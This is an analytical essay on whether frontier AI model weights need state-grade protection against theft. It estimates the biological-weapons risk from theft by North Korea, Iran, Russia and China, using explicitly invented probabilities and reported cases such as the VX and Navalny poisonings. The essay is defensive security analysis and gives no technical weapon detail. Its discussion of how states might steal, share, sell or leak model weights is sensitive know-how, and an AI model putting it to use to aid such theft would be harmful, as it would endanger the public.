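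Secrecy offers only partial protection from retaliation, because any unusual outbreak in South Korea would raise suspicion of the North, and each further attack would add to it. But a nuclear-armed state might survive being identified. Bennett and colleagues warn that North Korea could become bolder in peacetime if it expected its nuclear weapons to deter most responses.

Disease could also spread back into North Korea, where health care is poor and vaccines are scarce. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Cordesman (2018) reported that analysts disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought weak public health limited North Korea's ability to use biological weapons and left it highly vulnerable to a biological counterattack. Others thought its military had enough money to make progress regardless of civilian conditions.

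North Korea closed its borders for more than three years in response to COVID-19, which supports the view that its leaders fear epidemics. Edward Howell, writing in *The Spectator*, argues that the closure would have accelerated work on new weapons. That is possible, but he offers no direct evidence. A government that accepts such a long closure to keep a virus out also has good reason to avoid releasing one nearby. The fear applies mainly to contagious diseases, which are also the ones that could do the most harm worldwide.

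China would object too, since an epidemic in Korea could cross its border, but North Korea has acted despite Chinese objections before. Gabbard (2026) told senators that relations cooled because Beijing had opposed North Korea's nuclear and missile tests, and that Kim took steps to repair relations in 2025. The relationship is recovering even though he kept the weapons. China is still North Korea's most important trading partner, so its anger would hurt North Korea, but Kim may expect it to pass.

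### Conduct and official statements

The best evidence of North Korea's willingness to use a banned weapon is the killing of Kim Jong Nam, the leader's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport in February 2017. Two women appear to have attacked him with what a Malaysian autopsy identified as the nerve agent VX. North Korean officials denied the allegations and said he died of a heart attack, according to International Business Times. Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, a military specialist in Tokyo, told DW that the killing showed North Korea "had no concerns about using VX in a public space".

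The killing supports the covert motive more than any other. North Korea apparently used a chemical weapon in a busy airport in a country it wasn't fighting, and then denied it. It is less clear what its leaders learned. Investigators identified the poison and few foreigners believed the denial, which should discourage anyone who relies on secrecy, but no government responded with force. The target was one man with a possible claim to lead the country. Poisoning a rival is a much smaller step than starting an epidemic, so the killing is weak evidence about whether North Korea would carry out a mass attack.

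According to Radio Free Asia, the State Department wrote in its 2025 compliance report that North Korea could probably adapt covert devices for biological attacks and had already deployed such devices for chemical weapons. If this is true, North Korea has invested in ways to attack secretly, which fits the same motive. But a state may acquire such equipment for assassinations without planning anything larger.

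Bennett and colleagues also report an unconfirmed claim from about 1998, when a senior South Korean officer said he and his colleagues believed that the North had carried out a very limited biological experiment in the South to find out whether anyone would notice. If confirmed, this would be the most important evidence of all, but it is one officer's belief. The researchers conclude that North Korea has apparently avoided using biological weapons in peacetime, apart from reported tests on people.

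North Korea has published much more about when it would use nuclear weapons. Under a 2013 law, only the supreme commander can order their use, and the stated purposes are to repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state and to retaliate. In 2021 Kim said North Korea could make tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. A September 2022 law set out further conditions for nuclear use, which some analysts think lower the threshold. If they are right, North Korea would have less use for biological weapons as a step between conventional and nuclear war. However, public laws are partly written to frighten enemies, and Kim could ignore them.

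Official denials are weak evidence either way, because a state would deny a program whether or not it had one. North Korea denies having chemical weapons but refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Arms Control Association's *North Korea’s Other Weapons of Mass Destruction* records that North Korea signed the Geneva Protocol in 1989 and has not publicly admitted having a chemical stockpile. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production.

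*North Korea and Biological Weapons* (Harris, 2020), the Stimson Center review discussed earlier, shows that American statements about North Korea's intentions have also varied. In 2015 the Pentagon wrote only that North Korea might consider biological weapons an option. In 2019 the State Department claimed that North Korea planned to use them against American and South Korean forces. In the same report, the department admitted that its insight into the program was fragmented, so it probably knew little about any plans to use the weapons.

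This record makes it plausible that North Korea wants some biological weapons for secret attacks or as a last resort. It is much weaker evidence that Kim wants better ones. A simple weapon might serve either purpose, and his government has the most reason to fear the advanced, contagious kind that most worries people who study AI.

### Where the stolen money goes

UN experts said in 2024 that cyber thefts and other illicit finance could be funding about 40% of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction, according to The Straits Times. Gabbard told senators that the roughly $2 billion stolen in 2025 was helping fund the regime, including its strategic weapons.

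The 40% is a share of the programs' spending, so it doesn't show how much of the stolen money goes to weapons. The figure also predates the Bybit and Binance thefts. More importantly, it covers all weapons of mass destruction together, and nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles have always been the priority. There is no public estimate for biological weapons alone.

Recent spending is better evidence of what the leadership wants. Adam Farrar, a former White House official who worked on Korea, said there now seems to be enough money for conventional forces too, including new naval vessels and drone technology. What a government buys with unexpected money is a clue to what it felt it lacked. These purchases give no sign of more spending on biology, but they don't rule it out, because a secret laboratory would be cheap and hard to see.

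### Why North Korea would steal a model

A state could steal a model for reasons unrelated to biological or chemical weapons. North Korea's hackers could use a better model to find software flaws, write to engineers in convincing English and steal more cryptocurrency. Its scientists could use one for work on missiles, medicine or industry, and its AI institutes could study how it works. These reasons apply every day, whereas a biological weapons program might use the model only occasionally.

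North Korean hackers have stolen to support the country's weapons programs, which makes a weapons motive credible in general. However, no public report describes an order to steal an AI model for biological work.

Help with biological weapons is therefore more likely to be a by-product of a theft than its purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that North Korea has a 10% chance of stealing a frontier model for hacking or money, and that its biological weapons staff would then have a 20% chance of getting to use it. Together, these give the staff a 2% chance of getting the model this way. If the chance of a successful theft mainly for biology is 0.5%, the by-product is four times as likely. Even a moderate interest in biological weapons would be enough for the staff to use a model already in the country, because asking it questions would take almost no money or effort.

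How much stolen weights would help a weapons program depends largely on whether the hackers would share them. A hacking unit might keep the model secret even from other parts of the government, and a biological weapons program that hides its scientists from one another might not want them using another agency's computer. The leadership could overrule both, but only if it knew the model was useful for biology and cared enough to arrange access.

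The timing of the by-product is also arbitrary, because hackers who wanted help with software would take a model as soon as it was good at that, whether or not it was useful in biology. They might steal one that adds nothing to what biologists can already download, and then have no reason to steal again when a more dangerous model appears.

### Selling or trading the weights

North Korea has long sold weapons technology, including ballistic missile technology exported to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Morung Express' *North Korea in 'strongest strategic position' in decades* reports that US defence intelligence thinks North Korea will almost certainly keep marketing missile systems to other countries, and that the agency points to the missiles North Korea sent Russia for use in Ukraine.

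A stolen model would be easier to deliver than a missile, since the seller keeps the original and there is no cargo for another navy to intercept. But the buyer could resell it the next day, its value would fall as free models caught up, and the first sale might reveal the theft. A buyer would probably pay far less than the roughly $1.5 billion that North Korea stole from Bybit in 2025. North Korea could avoid some of these problems by keeping the weights and selling the model's answers, but a foreign weapons team would then have to trust North Korea with its questions.

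North Korea would more plausibly barter stolen weights with Russia than sell them openly. The American commander in South Korea said in 2025 that Russia was expanding its sharing of space, nuclear and missile technology in return for North Korea's help in Ukraine. The two countries' 2024 treaty already provides for joint work on AI. Russia has its own experienced people in biology, so it would probably value an American model mostly for other purposes.

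Iran has bought from North Korea before and has more to learn, but Gabbard said that Iran received very limited or no support from Russia, China and North Korea in its wars of 2025 and 2026. These countries cooperate selectively, and North Korea may not want to risk its best stolen asset for a weakened partner.

Even if Kim has no wish to start an epidemic, he might sell a stolen model to someone who does. There is no public evidence that North Korea has sold or traded a stolen model. Its missile sales show that it will sell dangerous technology, but the buyers were states, so the sales are weak evidence that it would supply terrorists.

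### Iran's incentives before and after the strikes

Iran publicly objects to weapons of mass destruction on religious grounds. Ali Khamenei, its Supreme Leader until the 2026 war, declared in a 2010 message to a disarmament conference in Tehran that using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons was forbidden. People who take this seriously point out that being caught ignoring its own leader's ruling would harm a religious government.

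Sceptics reply that a ban on use does not clearly cover research or an ability to produce weapons quickly, which is most of what the State Department suspects in biology. They add that Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, held that preserving the state could override other religious duties. A ruling also depends on the authority of the person who gave it, so Khamenei's death leaves his successor freer to decide differently. The ruling probably made an open program less likely while Khamenei lived, but it is a poor guide to what Iran will do now.

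Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran also support both sides. Iranian diplomats present their country as a victim that would never inflict such suffering on others, and many veterans still live with their injuries. But Iran learned during that war that foreign governments would not protect it, and by American accounts it responded with its own chemical program.

Since then the United States and Israel have bombed the nuclear sites that might have given Iran a stronger deterrent. Gabbard described the enrichment program as "obliterated" in June 2025 and said Iran had made no effort to rebuild it by March 2026. The BESA Center predicts that Iran will turn to chemical and biological weapons instead, which is plausible because a laboratory is cheaper and easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

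Biological weapons would be a bad replacement, though. Iran could deter an attack only by revealing that it had them, which would expose a treaty violation and invite more strikes. Israel has already bombed sites that it said were used for chemical weapons work. Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea in Seoul, said Iran's experience confirmed to North Koreans that nuclear weapons are the only guarantee of security, according to *Urgent Need for Creditable Negotiations About North Korea's Nuclear Status* (2026). Kim has also cited the attack on Iran to justify keeping his nuclear weapons.

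Gabbard expected that a hostile government in Tehran, if it survived, would spend years rebuilding its missiles and drones. If she is right, Iran would probably use a stolen model first to repair its military industry and improve its hacking. The strikes may have made a hidden biological option more attractive to some Iranian officials, but they have also made it more dangerous to pursue.

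## A worked comparison with Russia, China and non-state groups

Whether North Korea is the main reason, where biological weapons are concerned, to guard frontier weights depends on how it compares with Russia and China. China probably has the strongest reasons to steal a frontier model, and Russia, according to American accounts, has a highly capable biological weapons program. Multiplying the values for the six conditions shows how much these states must differ for North Korea to rank first.

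### The six conditions as a product

For any one state, the biological risk that state-grade protection removes is:

> chance that it tries × fall in its chance of success × chance that it can run the model × added chance of a weapon × chance of use × harm

The added chance of a weapon combines the fourth and fifth conditions and counts only what the stolen model adds to the best open-weight one. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the conditions don't have to be independent. The six conditions don't include harm, but attacks can differ enormously in scale.

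The second term is how much protection lowers a thief's chance of success, because protection makes no difference if the thief would fail without it or succeed despite it.

The table uses invented numbers for a five-year period and compares a developer at SL3, which should stop criminals, with one at SL4, which should stop most standard state operations. The chance of running the model includes the chance that the state's weapons staff get to use it, and the chance of use includes an accidental release.

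| | North Korea | Iran | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it tries | 30% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of success at SL3 | 50% | 22% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of success at SL4 | 10% | 2% | 50% | 60% |
| Fall in chance of success (points) | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that it can run the model | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Added chance of a weapon (points) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of use | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
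| Chance that SL4 prevents an attack | 180 in a million | 9 in a million | 30 in a million | 12 in a million |

If all attacks do equal harm, North Korea accounts for six times as much of the removed risk as Russia, 15 times as much as China and 20 times as much as Iran. Removing a 180-in-a-million chance of an attack that would kill ten million people would save 1,800 lives on average. At $10 million a life, close to the figures American regulators use, that is worth $18 billion.

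### Which inputs change the ranking

Dividing any one of North Korea's terms by six brings North Korea level with Russia. Some of the terms could easily be wrong by that much, but others probably couldn't.

The advantage of stolen weights over open-weight models is the least certain estimate, because no published trial has measured it. If open-weight models soon help almost as much with known weapons, North Korea's five points might shrink to half a point and its total to 18 in a million. North Korea would then rank below Russia if Russia's one point came from work on new weapons, where open-weight models might still lag. If the advantage shrank by the same proportion for every state, the total risk would fall but the ranking would stay the same.

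The chance that a state would try to steal weights is nearly as uncertain. If North Korea's chance were 5% instead of 30%, it would tie with Russia, and nobody has publicly reported a North Korean hacker looking for model files. This uncertainty matters much less for Russia and China, because their chances of trying are already high. Even if both were certain to try, Russia would reach only 75 in a million and China 15.

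The estimated chance that North Korea could run the model may also be six times too high, more because its hackers might not share the model with the weapons staff than because the country couldn't find eight chips.

The fall in North Korea's chance of success would have to shrink from 40 points to under seven. That could happen if its hackers nearly always failed against SL3, or if a second developer had an equally good model and stayed at SL3, since a thief could steal that one instead. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly states that some protections lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them. But a poorly protected second developer would reduce the benefit against every state, so it wouldn't by itself move Russia ahead.

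Harm has no upper limit, unlike the five probabilities. If Russia could deliver a weapon well enough to kill six times as many people, Russia would tie with North Korea even if every other number in the table were right.

Several of these estimates are probably wrong at once. If each of the five chances for North Korea and for Russia were typically too high or too low by a factor of three, independently of the others, North Korea would rank above Russia only about 70% of the time, despite its sixfold lead in the table.

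### Findings on Russia

In its 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department assessed that Russia had absorbed the Soviet biological weapons program instead of dismantling it, and could produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. A multimillion-dollar renovation continued in 2024 at a Defence Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists had studied viruses and worked on turning them into weapons. Russia's yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have never mentioned any of the ministry's sites.

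Russia rejects such findings. In 2021 its foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed an earlier edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The complaint is partly fair, because the intelligence is secret. But Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet program in 1992, so the disagreement is mainly about what Russia did with the people and laboratories it inherited. Either way, Russia has far more experience than North Korea is known to have.

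Newer evidence also bears on Russia's willingness to use banned weapons. In February 2026 five European governments said laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician who died in a Russian prison in 2024. They concluded that poisoning had very probably killed him, and accused Russia of violating both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). The Insider reported that Britain also said Russia had not renounced biological weapons.

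Russia called the accusations "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. That argument is weak because the treaty covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the treaty's lists.

The Navalny case resembles the killing of Kim Jong Nam with VX, since each state apparently poisoned one man whom its leader saw as a threat. Neither case is strong evidence of whether the state would start an epidemic. But anyone who treats Kim Jong Nam's killing as evidence about North Korea should treat Navalny's death as similar evidence about Russia. If both states are given a 10% chance of use, Russia's total rises to 60 in a million, a third of North Korea's.

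### Findings on China

American findings on China are weaker. The U.S. State Department thinks China had an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and doesn't know whether China ever eliminated it. It doesn't accuse China of running one now. Its current concern is military research on toxins, especially those from marine animals, which China leaves out of its yearly declarations. Its 2024 report mentioned "possible development of toxins for military purposes" (Arms Control Association, *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*), while the 2025 finding refers to research. China says it has always supported a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026).

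The State Department's 2025 report also said that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) quoted that wording but exaggerated it elsewhere in the article, writing that, according to the report, China "is using artificial intelligence for suspected bioweapons research". The report's judgement is about ability, and the same could be said of almost any country with good biologists. It also concerns tools that anyone can get, so it gives no reason to guard closed weights.

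China also has better alternatives to a stolen model than the other three states. Its companies make most of the strongest open-weight models and may have better ones they haven't released. For China, the added chance of a weapon should therefore include only what an American model adds to the best Chinese one, which may be very little. China ranks near the bottom of the table because it would gain little and is unlikely to use a weapon, even though it is by far the most likely to try to steal a model.

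### What experts could gain

Russia and China each gain only one point in the table because their specialists can already do most of what a model could help with. The main objection is that specialists could use a model to work faster or attempt harder problems.

US intelligence agencies have taken the second possibility seriously. Defense One (2026) reports that the 2024 threat assessment mentioned hypothetical new chemical weapons and materials that could make the Chinese or Russian military more competitive. In March 2026 Gabbard told senators that AI could help design weapons, but she did not say it had done so for biological ones. If the model raised Russia's chance of developing a new weapon by six percentage points instead of one, Russia would tie with North Korea, and nobody has evidence good enough to rule out an increase that large.

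The formula also treats a weapon as something a state either has or lacks. That works fairly well for a state without a weapon, but Russia probably has one already. For Russia, the added chance should be the chance that the model leads to a better weapon, and the harm should be only the extra harm that weapon would do. This could lower Russia's estimate if the model only makes an existing weapon slightly deadlier, or raise it if the model leads to a contagious agent that existing vaccines can't stop, which might add more harm than anything North Korea could make.

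Faster work is harder to include in the comparison, because its value depends on the period chosen. In an invented example, a Russian team would take six years to develop a new agent with the best open-weight models and four with a stolen model. A North Korean team would take ten years to make a known agent with the open-weight models and six with the stolen one. Only the Russian theft would change whether the team succeeds within five years, and only the North Korean theft would do so within eight, because Russia would have succeeded by then anyway.

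If open-weight models lag by only four to eight months, though, neither team would save years, so speed is a weak reason to put either state first. The reply from harder problems is stronger, because it applies when a model can do something that no open-weight model can. Anyone who accepts it should worry most about Russia, and also has a reason to want SL5, since Russia's best hackers would still have a good chance of getting past SL4.

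### Groups without a state behind them

Terrorist groups can rarely steal weights themselves from a developer that keeps out professional criminals. Gabbard told senators that al-Qaeda and ISIS, with probably up to 28,000 and 18,000 members, were weaker than at their peaks. She said that Islamist groups had turned more towards propaganda and inspiring individuals after setbacks to their ability to carry out large, complex attacks. A group like this might still want a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to maintain access to an AI company's network for a year.

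A non-state group could get the weights second-hand, however. A state that had stolen them might sell them, pass them to an ally or lose them. North Korean hackers have already left some of their written instructions where a security company could find them. The WannaCry outbreak is a precedent for others using what a state has lost, since it relied on a leaked exploit that was reportedly American.

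Protection strong enough to stop states therefore also helps against groups that could never defeat it themselves. Developers' policies don't always account for this. An earlier Anthropic policy required protection against theft by non-state attackers once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. This tied the level of protection to who might use the model, but beginners could use weights that a state had stolen, so a model that is dangerous in their hands may need protection against states as well.

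The table's numbers allow a rough estimate of this risk. Over five years, SL4 would prevent an average of 0.5 thefts: 0.24 by China, 0.12 each by Russia and North Korea, and 0.02 by Iran. Suppose that 4% of stolen models leak and that a group intent on mass murder has a 20% chance of obtaining and running a leaked copy. Suppose also that the model raises the group's chance of making a weapon by half a percentage point, and that the group has a 50% chance of using a weapon once it has made one. SL4 would then have a ten-in-a-million chance of preventing such an attack. The assumed increase from the model is small because beginners in the laboratory trial mostly failed with or without AI.

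Ten in a million is little more than a twentieth of North Korea's total, but it could be a serious underestimate. If the weights spread across the internet, many groups could try at once, and so could the weapons staff of any state. This risk depends on how often a state steals weights and how carelessly it handles them, regardless of how skilled its own biologists are, so China could be the largest source of leaks merely by stealing the most. A Chinese company that obtained an American model might also use it to improve its own open-weight models, and North Korea could then get some of the benefit by downloading them. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

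### Hacking and AI research

A stolen frontier model could also help a state break into computers or speed up its own AI research. Both uses take fewer steps than developing and using a biological weapon. A hacking unit that steals a model can use it the same day, without needing a laboratory or a decision to start an epidemic.

China and Russia account for most of this risk and, in the table, for 72% of the thefts that SL4 would prevent. Gabbard called them the most persistent and active cyber threats, and said China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to overtake the United States by 2030. North Korea would also gain from a better hacking model, but it has few chips to turn a lead in AI research into new models.

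If an attack killed ten million people, SL4's biological benefit against all four states would be worth about $23 billion, or $46 billion for each theft it prevented. The other reasons outweigh biology if an average theft would do more harm than this break-even figure in other ways. $46 billion seems modest for the theft of a model that could change which country leads in AI, but it is a lot for one that only helps with hacking. It is about seven times the roughly $6.4 billion that North Korea took from Binance in October 2026, by TRM Labs' estimate. If the attack killed one million people, the break-even figure would fall to $4.6 billion, less than that single theft. These amounts depend on the invented numbers, but they show that a large enough epidemic can make biology matter about as much as the other reasons, even at very low probabilities.

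Developers already set separate thresholds for these dangers. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each of its thresholds, and Google now has thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic added the threshold for moderately resourced state programs and split its AI research threshold into two, one for the ability to do all of an entry-level AI researcher's work and one for the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress (Anthropic (2026)).

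Developers may reach the research thresholds soon. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of them, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic had also become less sure with each successive model that its models could not replace a top specialist in biology, so it is unclear which danger comes first.

### Whether the security level would change without biology

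A developer has to choose one level of security for a model, and that level depends on whichever capability needs the most protection. A model that could automate AI research would need SL5 even if biological risk were ignored. Biological risk is still easy to explain, and when Anthropic described in 2026 how its policy worked, it used biology as its example of a capability that calls for stronger protection against theft.

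Even the biological case for SL5 depends mostly on the advanced states. Suppose that moving from SL4 to SL5 cuts the chance of a successful theft to 20% for China, 10% for Russia, 2% for North Korea and zero for Iran. With the table's other numbers, SL5 would prevent a further 93 attacks in a million, and Russia and China would account for 60% of them. North Korea accounts for 78% of the benefit of SL4, so the argument about weak programs mainly supports SL4.

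Biological risk would affect the security level a developer needs if a model became dangerous in biology before it could automate AI research or greatly help a skilled hacker. A developer that took North Korea seriously would then move to SL4, when it might have stayed at SL3 if it had ignored biology. This period might be short, because general models tend to improve at programming and biology together, and hacking ability alone may justify SL4.

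A developer's trusted staff are a particular weakness during such a gap. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy so that its third level of safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. That exclusion would probably cover a North Korean programmer hired under a false name. A developer that expects theft by China has the same reason to guard against these insiders, even if it sets aside the risk of biological weapons.

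The biological reason for securing weights may be the only one that applies to a model trained solely on biological data, since such a model may be useless to hackers and AI companies. It may also be much smaller than a general model, in which case limiting outgoing data would slow a thief far less. If North Korea's biologists are skilled enough to use such a model, its developer would need other defences at SL4, such as isolated storage, even if China's AI industry and hackers had no use for the weights.
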